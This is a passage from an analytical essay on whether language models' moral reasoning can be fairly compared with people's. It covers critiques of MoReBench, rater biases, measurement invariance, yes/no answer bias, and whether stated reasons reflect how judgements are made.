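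A separate set of 150 dilemmas tested whether models can reason within a given moral theory. The models' scores averaged about 65 for Kantian and utilitarian reasoning, 58 for virtue ethics and 57 for a theory that derives morality from bargains between self-interested people. Chiu and colleagues interpret this as partiality towards the first two theories. But each theory had its own dilemmas and rubrics, so the tests for some theories may have been harder.

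### Did the philosophers and the models do the same task?

Zhu and Lazar argue that MoReBench makes models look worse at moral reasoning than they are, because it scores the models' answers against rubrics written by philosophers. A rubric writer tries to list everything a good answer might contain, while someone writing an answer selects what matters most and builds an argument from it. The rubric writer would also leave out some of those points when writing a short answer.

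To make the tasks equal, Zhu and Lazar had models use MoReBench's main instructions to write rubrics for 100 of the dilemmas. The judge then decided whether each expert criterion matched a point in the model's rubric. In the table, parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, and their count is a rough measure of its size.

| Model | Experts' criteria covered by its rubric | Score of its open-ended answers |
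|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9 |
| LLaMA 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | 86.2% | 53.5 |
| Mistral (7 billion) | 85.7% | 54.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 (7 billion) | 83.1% | 58.4 |
| LLaMA 3.2 (3 billion) | 81.2% | 54.4 |

Both columns use the experts' weights. Zhu and Lazar infer that the models know most of the considerations that their answers leave out.

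They also counted the points that appeared in only one side's rubrics. In 100 dilemmas chosen to favour the experts, the rubrics from 11 models contained 5,748 points that the experts' rubrics lacked, and the experts' rubrics contained 2,542 points that the models' lacked. In one dilemma, a journalist is deciding whether to write an anniversary article about a band after allegations against its singer. Only the experts' rubric included the possibilities that another journalist would write the article anyway and that the rest of the band was blameless, while only GPT-5.4's included the ongoing investigation and the possible bias of the journalist, a lifelong fan.

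Finally, Zhu and Lazar attribute some of the low scores to how the experts worded their criteria. They matched 5,181 pairs of expert and model criteria that made nearly the same point, and checked the same answers against both. The answers met the models' criteria 89.4 per cent of the time and the experts' 81.4 per cent. In one pair, about a student who wants to keep a German shepherd at college, the expert's criterion required an answer that "honestly assesses" whether a small dormitory room is suitable and humane. The model's required only that the answer consider the dog's welfare and whether the dormitory suits it. The judge decided that the same answer met the model's criterion but not the expert's.

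MoReBench's instructions say that criteria should apply to most good answers, not just to one line of argument. GPT-5.4 checked all 11,450 of the experts' criteria in the public half of the benchmark and proposed new wording for those it flagged as breaking this rule. Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the changes. Together they rewrote 44 per cent of the criteria. The average score of 13 models then rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

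Zhu and Lazar conclude that models are much better at moral reasoning than MoReBench suggested. They limit this conclusion to structured dilemmas, and they concede that a rubric can't test whether an argument is free of fallacies or whether the argument supports its recommendation.

### How much of the reply holds up?

The argument about unequal tasks is sound. A score of 70 against an expert's rubric doesn't show that a model reasons worse than the expert, who might not have scored 100 either. It is less clear that the new results show good reasoning.

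The main problem is that nearly every model covers the experts' criteria. LLaMA 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, covered more of them than Gemini 2.5 Pro, although its open-ended answers scored 18 points lower. If coverage hardly separates a small model from one of the most capable, it is a poor measure of how well either reasons. Perhaps even small models can identify what is at stake in an ordinary dilemma, which is roughly how Zhu and Lazar interpret the result. Or the judge may have been too lenient, matching a specific point, such as the risk to the team's funding, with a vague one, such as considering the consequences of each option.

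A simple check would be to compare the experts' criteria for the Himalayan dilemma with a rubric that the same model wrote for a different dilemma. If the unrelated rubric covered 60 per cent of them, most of the 89 per cent would reflect generic points. A stricter comparison by Zhu and Lazar already suggests that the 89 per cent figure is somewhat too high. They used a program that measures how similar two sentences are, and found no close match in the models' rubrics for 46.5 per cent of the experts' points. This method misses matches with different wording, so the true coverage is probably between 53.5 and 89 per cent.

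Generic points also inflate the count of considerations that experts missed. Of the 5,748 points found only in the models' rubrics, 2,559 were about practical wisdom or framing. These points, such as connecting the reasoning to the conclusion or presenting the dilemma in a balanced way, are good advice for any dilemma. Points about consequences, harms and benefits made up 36 per cent of the points only the experts had and 15 per cent of the points only the models had.

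The 44 per cent figure depends on a strict judge. In a sample of 100 dilemmas, three models checked the experts' criteria for generality. GPT-5.4 failed 48 per cent of them and Kimi K2.5 failed 30 per cent, while 23.8 per cent of the criteria failed with all three judges. Each judge failed the experts' criteria more often than those written by models, so the experts' criteria are probably more specific. But MoReBench's instructions also told the experts to make each criterion "highly specific to the moral case". The prompt for the generality check left this out, so a criterion could fail because an expert had followed that instruction.

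The 18.4-point rise is what we should expect when criteria become easier to meet. In a dilemma about whether to take medication, one original criterion required the answer to describe the bad precedent of habitually ignoring a therapist's advice. That was too narrow, since a thoughtful answer could leave it out. The new version requires the answer to address why the therapist's recommendation matters and why the patient hesitates, which almost any answer would do. It also combines two points, a fault that Zhu and Lazar find in the experts' criteria. On the rewritten criteria, three of the larger models rose from an average of 58.5 to 96.3 and two small ones from 54.1 to 94.4, so nearly all the scores are too high to show which models reason well.

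The original criteria did not separate these models much better. Before the rewrite, Gemma 3 (4 billion parameters) scored 69.7 on open-ended answers and GPT-5.4 scored 70.2. Either a very small model reasons about ordinary dilemmas almost as well as GPT-5.4, or the rubrics give points mainly for mentioning things.

The Himalayan rubric provides some evidence for the second explanation. Only three of its 20 criteria, worth 8 of the 51 points, concern weighing values against each other or connecting them to the conclusion. An answer could list the danger to Alex, the research, the grant and everyone's reputation, then recommend continuing without explaining why the research is worth the risk, and still score well. Because the judge checks criteria one at a time, it may also miss a contradiction between two parts of an answer that each meet a criterion.

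Zhu and Lazar say that without human answers to the same dilemmas, no one can tell whether a model's score is above or below human level. MoReBench contains a few such answers. The experts who argued for opposite actions averaged 0.53 and 0.55, but the paper leaves the scale unclear. Its text describes scores from 0 to 100, which would put the experts at 53 and 55, below all 13 models in Zhu and Lazar's main comparison, but its formula gives scores from −1 to 1, which would put them at about 77 out of 100, above all 13. The experts also wrote only about 500 words each. Publishing their scores on the same scale as the models', with the same word limit for both, would do more to settle the dispute than rewriting the rubrics further.

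### Finding what matters among irrelevant facts

Most test dilemmas make the stakes explicit. Everything in the Heinz story bears on whether he should steal the drug, so even a mediocre reasoner can list the relevant facts. A study by Kilov and colleagues, also including Lazar, made the relevant facts harder to identify. In one of its stories, a volunteer for a cat rescue visits a family that wants to adopt. It has been raining, a train passes and dogs bark. The children are thin, wear threadbare clothes and try to hug him. The volunteer's boss tells him not to tell anyone else what he saw. To answer well, a reasoner has to recognize that the children may be neglected, which is never stated in the story.

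For each story, people and models listed up to five morally relevant features, divided 100 points among them by importance, gave a reason for each, recommended an action, and said what else they would want to know. Other people then saw pairs of answers and chose the better one from each pair. The models were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, DeepSeek Chat, Llama 3.3, GPT-4o and o1.

The first experiment used 12 published stories, including Heinz's, and 595 raters. Models generally did better than people without philosophical training. The second experiment used 586 raters and 12 new stories that contained irrelevant details, and it added answers by professional philosophers. Three models did significantly worse than the untrained people at identifying relevant features. The researchers estimated each model's strength from how often raters preferred its answers. The formula from the kidney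 example converts a difference in strength into an expected share of wins.

| Model | Difference from untrained people | Expected share of wins against them |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | −0.35 | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | −0.21 | 45% |
| DeepSeek Chat | −0.14 | 47% |

Claude and Gemini also did worse at weighting the features, by 0.34 and 0.17. The other three models did not differ significantly from people on either task, and no model was significantly worse at giving reasons or reaching a conclusion. The direction of the difference reversed, which Kilov and colleagues call striking, but the effects are small. Even Claude's answers would be rated better than a person's in about two comparisons in five. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may do better.

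The new stories differed from the old ones in more than their irrelevant details. They concerned different problems, they were less likely to be in the models' training data, and different people answered and rated them. Giving the same reasoners each new story with and without the irrelevant details would isolate the effect of those details. The researchers also compared the models' answers with the best human answer to each story rather than a typical one.

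Still, limiting the number of considerations is an easy way to test whether a reasoner can tell which ones matter, which MoReBench mostly doesn't test. A model can do well on a long rubric by listing every conceivable consideration, but in this study it had only five places to fill and had to leave out the rain and the train.

### What do human raters respond to?

When people decide which answer is better, the reliability and validity of their judgments need checking too. In Kilov's second experiment, eight raters judged each pair of answers to a story, and on average 73 per cent of them agreed on the winner. That is not much more than the average of about 64 per cent expected if they had all chosen at random. They also didn't rate the philosophers' answers above those of untrained people. Perhaps philosophical training doesn't help with such stories, or these raters couldn't recognize when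 it did.

In a moral Turing test, raters compare a machine's moral answers with a person's. Eyal Aharoni and colleagues (2024) ran a well-known version using ten pairs of answers about whether and why certain acts were wrong. Undergraduates had written one answer in each pair and GPT-4 had written the other. Neuroscience News' *AI Outperforms Humans in Moral Judgments* reports that 299 American adults rated the answers without knowing who had written them. They rated GPT-4's answers higher on almost every quality, including virtuousness, intelligence and trustworthiness.

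If raters preferred GPT-4's answers only because they were better written, the ratings are weak evidence about moral reasoning. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), a reply in the same journal, attributes the preference to style. This is plausible because models write fluently and students answering a researcher's questions have little reason to polish their prose. Kilov and colleagues also acknowledge that style may have influenced their raters. Style alone seems less likely to explain the reversal in their study, though, because fluent prose should have helped the models in both experiments.

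Even when the source of each answer is hidden, raters may suspect which one is the model's and let their opinion of AI affect the score. When Aharoni's participants later had to guess which answers came from a computer, they did significantly better than chance. *A moral Turing test* (2026), a series of experiments published by Google DeepMind, also found that people identified the source of a justification more often than chance, though less than 75 per cent of the time.

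Raters may also prefer an answer because they agree with its verdict, which Lind's test was designed to detect. *The Moral Turing Test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2024) found that people and models both tended to reject utilitarian choices in complex dilemmas, but that the models were more sensitive to whether the dilemma was framed personally. A person and a model may therefore reach different verdicts, so researchers should pair answers that reach the same one.

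To separate style from reasoning, an editor could write a plain and a polished version of every answer without changing its argument. Different raters would see different versions. With invented average ratings out of 7, the results might look like this.

| Who wrote the argument | Plain wording | Polished wording |
|---|---|---|
| People | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Model | 4.2 | 5.2 |

Polishing raises an argument's score by 1.0, whether a person or the model wrote it, while the model's arguments score only 0.2 higher than people's when both are equally polished. A study that compared people's plain answers with the model's polished ones would find a gap of 1.2 and could easily report all of it as better moral reasoning.

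## When can a person's score and a model's score be put on the same scale?

A person's score and a model's score can be put on the same scale only if scores depend on the property being measured in the same way for both. Researchers have checked this condition mainly with personality questionnaires, where it usually fails for language models. Comparing how scores change between cases, or how they relate to each other, requires weaker assumptions than comparing the scores themselves.

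### The argument for a shared framework

The claim that GPT-4 reasons at the level of a graduate student depends on an argument that researchers seldom spell out:

1. Structure is a property of expressed reasoning, such as a written answer.
2. People and models can express reasoning in the same task.
3. Researchers can apply one scoring rule to both sets of answers.
4. Therefore the scores are comparable.

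We can measure the structure of the reasoning in a text without knowing where the text came from. A proof is valid whoever wrote it, and a passage that connects two perspectives still connects them if the writer copied it. But a critic can object that structure belongs to the thinking behind the words. Kohlberg wanted to know how a boy thought, and the boy's words were only evidence of that. Two people could give identical answers about Heinz, one by working through the dilemma and the other by remembering a textbook. The score therefore describes the text, and we need further evidence that its author would reason as well about the next case.

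Giving people and models the same words also doesn't guarantee that they do the same task. A person in a laboratory may be tired by the sixth dilemma, remember what she said about the first, and assume that the researcher wants her own opinion. A model usually gets each question in a fresh conversation, and its training may have rewarded balanced overviews. Zhu and Lazar raised a related problem about scoring short answers against long rubrics. Researchers can remove some of these differences, for instance by giving people and models the same word limit and asking both to argue for a verdict. They can test whether the remaining differences matter by, for example, giving some people only one dilemma and checking whether their scores differ from those of people who answered several.

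Using one scoring rule for people and models is harder to defend. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, imagine putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm. A reading of 0 would not mean that the robot was dead. They argue that a model's score on a psychological test likewise need not have its usual meaning, because researchers calibrated the test on people. But a bathroom scale, also designed for people, would weigh the robot correctly, because the robot has a weight, though it has no heartbeat. A shared rule is therefore easier to defend for integrative complexity, which is defined only by what a passage contains, than for a Kohlberg stage, which is meant to mark how far a person has developed.

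Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow. A judge that adds half a point for polished prose applies the same rule to people and models but still favours models. For equal scores to mean equal structure, the test also needs measurement invariance.

### The three levels of measurement invariance

Psychologists often describe a response to a test item with the equation

response = intercept + loading × latent trait + error.

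The latent trait is the property researchers want to measure but can't observe directly, such as how strongly someone prefers post-conventional reasons. The loading is how much the response changes when the trait rises by one unit. The intercept is the response expected when the trait is zero, so it changes if a habit shifts all of a group's answers by the same amount. The error covers everything else, including chance.

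A test is fully invariant if people and models with the same degree of a trait give the same spread of answers. Researchers usually check this in steps, and each level in the table adds a requirement to the one above it.

| Level | What must be the same in both groups | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items go with which trait | Whether the test has the same general structure |
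| Metric | The loadings | How much scores change, and how they relate to other measures |
| Scalar | The intercepts | Average scores |

The claim that models reason at a higher stage than adults compares averages, so it requires scalar invariance.

### How a one-point bias makes equals look different

Suppose a person and a model both have a trait of 4 on a scale from 1 to 5. The model also has an agreement bias, which adds one point to its answer whatever the statement. Each responds to two statements:

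- A law is binding only if everyone it applies to could reasonably accept it.
- A law can be binding even if some people it applies to could not reasonably accept it.

Agreeing with the second statement indicates a lower trait, so researchers reverse its score by subtracting the answer from 6.

| | Person | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Latent trait | 4 | 4 |
| Answer to "binding only if" | 4 | 5 |
| Answer to "can be binding even if" | 2 | 3 |
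| Score from "binding only if" alone | 4 | 5 |
| Score from "can be binding even if" alone | 4 | 3 |
| Average of the two scores | 4 | 4 |

The model would score one point above the person on a test made up of statements like "binding only if", and one point below on a test made up of the opposite kind. The loadings are the same for the person and the model, so metric invariance holds, but the model's intercepts are one point higher, so scalar invariance fails.

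Using both kinds of statement cancels the bias here, but not always. A model with a trait level of 5 would answer 5 and 2 because the scale has no 6, so its average score would be 4.5 instead of 5.

Some moral test scores are already unaffected by this bias. Adding a point to every rating leaves the P score unchanged because it uses only rankings. It also leaves the C score unchanged, as long as no rating hits the end of the scale, because C depends on how ratings vary. Other response biases can still affect both scores. For example, GPT-3 tended to pick statements by their position in the list, which directly affected its P score.

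### Do models' answers have the same latent structure?

In a sample of 470 people, the statement "I am someone who is inventive, finds clever ways to do things" had a loading of 0.60 on open-mindedness, which means that the trait explained 36 per cent (0.60 squared) of the variation in their answers. When Sühr and colleagues gave the same questionnaire to GPT-4 100 times, the loading was 0.25, so the trait explained about 6 per cent. In GPT-4's answers, the statement's loading on neuroticism was almost as high, at 0.24.

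This is a large failure of metric invariance, but the comparison is uneven because, as with the Q-sorts, the human figure reflects differences between people, while the model's reflects differences between reruns of the same model.

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, compared 56 models, each treated as one respondent, with 20,993 people on a 300-item personality questionnaire. People who agree that they worry about things tend to disagree that they keep their cool, so average agreement with the two kinds of neuroticism statement had a correlation of −0.82 across people. Across models the correlation was +0.68, meaning that models that agreed more with one kind of statement also tended to agree more with the opposite kind.

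The correlation ρ gives the share of variation between respondents that comes from bias instead of the trait:

bias share = (1 + ρ)/2.

A tendency to agree or disagree with statements regardless of their content accounted for 9 per cent of the variation in neuroticism scores among people and 84 per cent among models. Across the five personality traits, the share was 9 to 16 per cent for people and 81 to 90 per cent for models. A high share doesn't by itself mean that every model is very biased, since it would also be high if the models hardly differed in personality. The ten proprietary models were less biased than the 46 open ones. Some models tended to agree and others to disagree, so researchers can't correct the bias by subtracting the same amount from every model's score.

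Bias can also make a test look reliable. On questionnaires with few or no reversed statements, the models' Cronbach's alpha was 0.85 to 0.96, which researchers would normally take as a sign of a coherent trait. On balanced tests, this consistency almost disappeared. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) summarizes similar results from Dorner and colleagues' (2023) study of three models. In that study, agreement bias reached 1.5 points, and the models' answers did not form the five groups found in human answers, even where alpha was acceptable.

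In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 50 models 45 questionnaires, on subjects from empathy to values and well-being, to find out what organizes the models' answers. One dimension, which they call the Pinocchio dimension, accounted for 47.1 per cent of the variation in the questionnaire scores. Models at one end endorsed statements about inner experience more readily, and those at the other end gave more socially desirable answers.

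Without human answers to the same 45 questionnaires, we can't tell how unusual 47.1 per cent is. The interpretation is also partial, because human ratings of the statements' meaning explained only 22.1 per cent of the variation in how closely the statements were tied to the dimension. Still, the result suggests that moral test items worded as claims about feelings could make a model seem less responsive to care than it is. A person who rejects "I could not live with myself if I let her die" probably cares less about that reason, while a model may reject it because its training discourages claims about feelings.

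None of these studies measured the structure of moral reasoning, but they are relevant because agreement and position biases depend largely on question format, and many moral tests use the same formats.

### Yes, no and the order of the options

Someone who approves of Heinz's theft should answer yes to "Do you approve of Heinz stealing the drug?" and no to "Do you oppose Heinz stealing the drug?" Suppose a model answers yes to the first question 20 per cent of the time and no to the second 90 per cent of the time. Its average support for the theft is 55 per cent. The difference, 0.20 − 0.90 = −0.70, measures how far the form of the question biases the model towards "no". A researcher would report strong disapproval from the first question alone and strong approval from the second alone.

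A model's tendency to answer "no" may come from a preference for the word itself, for whichever option comes last, or for the negative verdict. Haonan Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated these effects by switching the question, the order of the options and their labels, including neutral labels such as A and B. The study collected 1.35 million answers from ten models to 20 established dilemmas, under various reasoning settings.

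Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest difference, −0.91, with reasoning off. A bias towards the word "no" accounted for −0.70 of this, and a bias towards the last option for −0.21. GPT-5.6 Luna looked nearly unbiased on the same check, at −0.08. But with neutral labels and no reasoning, it had a bias of +0.42 towards the affirmative verdict, whichever label that verdict carried. In a yes-or-no question, the affirmative verdict always comes with the word "yes", so a bias against the word could hide a bias towards the verdict. Asking both whether a model approves and whether it opposes is useful, but it doesn't catch every bias.

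Reasoning before answering reduced Sonnet's difference by 0.70 and Luna's pull only to 0.22. The biases were strongest where a model was close to undecided, which is a problem for moral research because dilemmas are meant to be hard. A dilemma that divides people may be easy for a model, and the same bias would then affect the people's scores and the model's score by different amounts.

People's scores seem to depend less than models' scores on how researchers ask the questions, at least for personality. *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) found that people's scores hardly changed when the questions were asked in different ways, with intraclass correlations of 0.88 to 0.94 (1 means identical scores). The scores of the four models tested were generally less stable. Audits cited in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*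 (2026) found that small changes to the order, wording or labels of the answers could affect models' results on moral benchmarks.

Free text avoids much of the problem. When Huang let the models state a decision in their own words, they committed to one in 97.5 per cent of 23,035 answers. Two LLM judges from different model families agreed on the decision, or the lack of one, 99.3 per cent of the time. The decisions also correlated with the models' ratings of the same acts on graded scales, with a median of 0.87. This is good evidence that free text records verdicts better. Recording structure is harder, because judges agree much less often about how an argument works than about what it recommends.

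### Do the scores match what models do?

Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models questionnaires on sexism, racism and moral values. When they reworded the statements, most models kept their answers about as often as 150 people did. When they reversed the order of the answer options, some models became very inconsistent. Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 19 per cent of its answers on the sexism questionnaire, and Llama 3.1 8B kept 28 per cent on the racism one. The researchers did not test the reversed order on people, but cite earlier work in which it had little or no effect.

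They then compared the scores with the models' behaviour in more realistic tasks. For sexism, the models wrote reference letters for male and female candidates. For racism, they recommended neighbourhoods to Black and white users. For morality, they gave advice on dilemmas such as whether to stand up to an authority figure. The questionnaire scores had only weak positive or negative correlations with this behaviour. For sexism and racism the correlations were negative, so the models that seemed least prejudiced on the questionnaires tended to behave worst. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, had a low sexism score but filled women's letters with words about warmth.

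This is a serious warning against using such scores to predict behaviour, but the size of the mismatch is uncertain. The comparison with behaviour covered only sixteen models, and with so few, a correlation weaker than about 0.5 could easily be due to chance. The same limit applies to the encouraging results. Jung and colleagues say that models' scores on different tests are related as theory predicts, but the three correlations were 0.47, 0.43 and −0.37. Each questionnaire was also compared with only one behavioural task, and no people did those tasks, so people's answers might match their reference letters poorly too.

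A model's answers to one moral questionnaire can also conflict with its answers to another. *Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?* (Nunes, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 were reasonably consistent within each of two moral tests, but the abstract values they expressed in one did not match their concrete judgements in the other. A researcher who gave only one of the tests would have missed this mismatch.

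### The same judgement with different motives

A model can also match people's average judgements without matching how those judgements relate to each other. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026) used a story about a physician who learns that a colleague is billing for treatments that were never given. The physician stays silent, or reports the fraud to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. Five models and two samples of people rated the physician's character and motives on six-point scales.

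The models' ratings of character mostly agreed with people's. Across the four versions of the story, the models' average ratings correlated at 0.90 to 0.95 with those of one human sample. But a high correlation is easy to get with only four averages. Llama-3.1-8B had a correlation of 0.92 even though it rated the physician who went to the newspaper no higher than the one who stayed silent.

The motives differed more. This table shows how the average ratings changed when the physician reported the fraud instead of staying silent.

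| Rating | People | Five models |
|---|---|---|
| Moral character | +1.23 | +0.62 to +2.61 |
| Acting from duty | +2.55 | +0.62 to +4.95 |
| Wanting to help others | −0.01 | +0.65 to +3.52 |
| Wanting to harm a colleague | +0.66 | −0.38 to +0.49 |

Every model thought that a physician who reported the fraud was keener to help others than one who stayed silent, but people did not. People also suspected more hostility. A constant agreement bias can't explain this, because it would raise the ratings of both physicians equally and leave the difference between them unchanged.

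Hostility ratings were also less closely tied to character ratings in four of the five models than in people. For people, each extra point of hostility went with a character rating 0.13 to 0.15 points lower. For most models, the change ranged from 0.07 points lower to 0.01 points higher. This evidence is weaker because models gave the highest possible rating to all three duty items in 45 to 71 per cent of answers, and ratings bunched at the end of a scale can make relationships look weaker than they are. The study also used a single story, and the ratings don't show whether anyone judged the motive before the character.

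### What counts as one respondent?

A respondent in a study of people is a person, but in a study of models it could be a model, a model with a particular prompt, or a single answer. The choice affects how much evidence a study has.

Suppose researchers collect 100 answers from each of ten models. If answers from the same model have a correlation of r = 0.8, the usual formula for clustered data gives an effective sample size of

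n / (1 + (m − 1)r) = 1000 / (1 + 99 × 0.8) ≈ 12,

where n is the total number of answers and m is the number per model. For a conclusion about models in general, the 1,000 answers are worth about as much as 12 independent ones. Wu and Dreher make the same point, that drawing more answers from a model gives repeated samples from one system. For the same reason, Huang based the uncertainty of each estimate on at most 18 dilemmas, not on 1.35 million answers.

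Ten models may not be ten independent respondents. Sühr and colleagues note that a public leaderboard lists about 4,500 models, but many come from a few base models. The 17 models in Jung and colleagues' study come from about five families. Models from the same developer can still differ widely. In Plisiecki and colleagues' study, GPT-5.4 scored 1.4 and GPT-5.4 Pro scored −10.3 on the Pinocchio dimension, where scores ran from about −10 to 8. Researchers should record which models are related and estimate how similar they are, rather than assume they are identical or independent.

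Telling a model to answer as different people doesn't create a population of respondents. Wu and Dreher gave their models an age, a gender and student status to match the human samples. A 15.7-year age difference changed the average ratings by at most 0.22 points, and usually by less than 0.10.

The model's settings matter too. Some models let users choose how much they reason, but the setting doesn't always have the expected effect. At its low-effort setting, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did no reasoning in 96.5 per cent of Huang's trials. Developers can also change a hosted model without changing its name. Any report of a result for "Claude" or "GPT" should therefore give the model version, the date, the exact prompt and the amount of reasoning used.

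### Famous dilemmas

A model's training data may include thousands of discussions of the Heinz dilemma, along with the scoring rules. Some human participants also know the dilemma from a psychology course, but researchers can ask about this and exclude them. Screening models is harder because most can't reliably report what was in their training data, and developers seldom publish it.

Familiarity with a test could raise a model's score, because the model may repeat a high-stage answer from a textbook. It could also make the test seem more valid than it is. Meyer and colleagues found that models' scores depended less on the direction of the statements in personality questionnaires than in tests of attitudes to risk. They suggest this may be because the training data contains more about personality tests.

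Jung and colleagues reworded their questionnaires partly to guard against memorization. Rewording helps if a model has memorized the exact text, but the model could still recognize the Heinz dilemma if Heinz became a woman called Maria and the drug became a vaccine. A better check is to write new dilemmas, as Tanmay and colleagues did. These must stay private, because once published they could enter the next model's training data.

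### Which people?

There is no single human score to compare with a model's, as the conflicting benchmarks for the DIT showed.

Two groups of people can answer nearly the same question differently. Wu and Dreher's smaller sample came from a university mailing list and a psychology magazine's website. Its average age was 34, and 30 per cent were students. The larger sample came from an online panel. Its average age was 49, and 6 per cent were students. The older group rated the physician's sense of duty 0.34 points lower. The stories also differed slightly, so age may not be the reason, but a model that matched one group exactly would not have matched the other.

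The right comparison depends on the question. To find out whether a chatbot could replace a hospital's ethics adviser, researchers should compare it with ethics advisers. To find out whether it reasons like its users, they need a sample of those users, answering in their own languages. To find out whether it reasons better than most people, they need each person's score, because an average doesn't show how many people the model outscored.

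### Three policies

One policy is to use human tests unchanged, which takes little effort and allows comparison with decades of human results. This is reasonable for finding out whether a model can do the task, or whether its answers change with the language. But a claim that a model scores above the average adult requires scalar invariance, which researchers using the DIT or the MCT on models have rarely, if ever, tested.

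Sühr and colleagues would instead build tests for AI systems alone. Researchers could then measure how models actually differ and drop human traits that may mean nothing in a model. They could also run experiments that are impossible with people, such as asking the same model again with no memory of its first answer. But a test designed for models isn't necessarily valid. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* presents one, and models' descriptions of themselves still didn't match their behaviour. A hospital also couldn't use a test that only models take to find out whether a chatbot reasons about end-of-life care as well as its doctors do.

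The remaining option is to give people and models the same task and compare how much their scores change rather than the scores themselves. Suppose a scorer rates every model answer 0.8 stages too high. When the story is changed so that the drug no longer works, a person's score falls from 3.9 to 3.4 and a model's falls from 5.3 to 4.8. Both fall by 0.5, so the inflation doesn't affect the comparison. This method needs metric invariance but not scalar invariance. It can miss an increase in a model that already gets the top score, and similar changes don't show that two reasoners are equally good.

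This is the best of the three policies for comparing people with models. Tests built for models are better for comparing models with each other. Absolute scores are defensible mainly for properties of a text, such as integrative complexity, and only after researchers have checked that the scoring works the same way for text by people and text by models.

### A protocol for a fair comparison

1. Before collecting data, name the property, the group of people and the result that would count against the claim. "Models reason better than people" is too vague to test. "These models change their argument when a relevant fact changes at least as often as nurses do" is specific enough.

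2. Write new dilemmas and keep them private. Give each one several versions, some that change a relevant fact and some that change only names and places. Add a few famous dilemmas to measure how much familiarity matters.

3. Give everyone the same instructions and word limit, and let them answer in their own words. If the test needs fixed options, vary their order and labels, ask about both approving and opposing, and include reversed statements.

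4. Recruit enough people to show how individuals differ, and supervise them so that they don't use chatbots. Choose models from as many developers as possible. Use several prompts and repeated runs, and keep track of which answers come from the same model and which models are related.

5. Mix the answers together and hide who wrote them. Score each argument in its original wording and in a plain rewrite. If an LLM judge does the scoring, have people check a large sample from both groups.

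6. Test the scoring for invariance. Experts could carefully rate 200 of the plain rewrites, half of them from people and half from models, as a stand-in for the latent trait. Suppose the judge's scores for the original answers equal 0.3 + 0.9 × the experts' rating for people and 1.1 + 0.9 × the experts' rating for models. The loadings match, but the judge scores models 0.8 too high. Researchers could then compare changes in the scores, but not averages unless they corrected the difference and confirmed the correction on new answers. If the loadings differed too, they shouldn't compare the judge's scores at all.

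7. Check whether the score predicts anything. Someone who scores high should handle new cases better, and this should hold to a similar degree in people and in models. If it holds only for people, the model's score doesn't mean what a person's does.

8. Publish the full spread of scores for each group and each dilemma, with the model versions, dates, prompts and amount of reasoning. Calculate the uncertainty from the number of independent people, models and dilemmas, not from the number of answers.

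## Do stated reasons show how a judgement was reached?

Stated reasons are weak evidence of how a person or a model reached a judgement. People sometimes sincerely defend views they never held, and models often don't mention a cue that changed their answer. A better test is to change the case and check whether the judgement changes as the stated reasons imply.

### People who judge first and explain later

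Kohlberg assumed that the reasons people gave him were close to the ones they judged by. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt challenged this in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001). In his social intuitionist model, a story such as Heinz's first triggers an intuition, a quick sense that the act is right or wrong that comes without any awareness of reasoning, and this produces the judgement. People usually start reasoning later, when they have to defend the judgement to others, and they then argue like a lawyer building a case for a client. The model is "social" because these reasons mainly affect other people, by triggering new intuitions in them. Haidt allows that people sometimes reason their way to a judgement, but he thinks this is rare. If he is right, a person's Kohlberg stage describes how well they defend a judgement and may reveal little about how they reached it.

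Haidt's best-known evidence is moral dumbfounding, in which people keep a verdict after running out of reasons for it. In an unpublished study from 2000, Haidt, Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy interviewed 30 students about the Heinz dilemma and about several acts that seem repellent but harmless. In one story, an adult brother and sister sleep together once, use two forms of contraception, enjoy it and keep it secret. Students who objected that a child might have birth defects were reminded of the contraception. Many gave up one reason after another, still said the act was wrong, and admitted they couldn't explain why. They found it much easier to give reasons about Heinz, so the dilemma Kohlberg relied on may make people's judgements look more reasoned than they usually are.

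Critics reply that the students had good reasons, which the interviewer wrongly dismissed. Daniel Jacobson (2012) points out that the siblings took a serious risk with their relationship. That can be wrong even if it turns out well, just as driving home drunk is wrong even if the driver arrives safely. Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) found that many participants did not believe the story's assurance that nobody would be harmed, and that others thought breaking the norm against incest was wrong in itself. After excluding both groups, they found hardly any dumbfounding.

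McHugh and colleagues (2020) objected that agreeing with a reason on a questionnaire doesn't show that a judgement rests on it. They checked whether participants agreed with the reason, stated it unprompted and applied it consistently in other situations. Few did all three, and dumbfounding reappeared. How common dumbfounding is remains uncertain, but this test is a better standard than asking people whether they have a reason. For example, someone who condemns the siblings because of the risk should also object to other private acts that are equally risky.

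### Defending the opposite view

Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg (2012) got people to justify positions they had not taken. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, 160 participants rated their agreement with 12 moral statements on a paper form. The researchers then used a magician's trick to reverse the meaning of two statements while leaving the ratings unchanged, so someone who had agreed that an act was defensible now appeared to have agreed that it was not. When asked to explain their answers, 69 per cent of participants missed at least one of the two reversals. Many argued clearly and coherently for the opposite of their original view.

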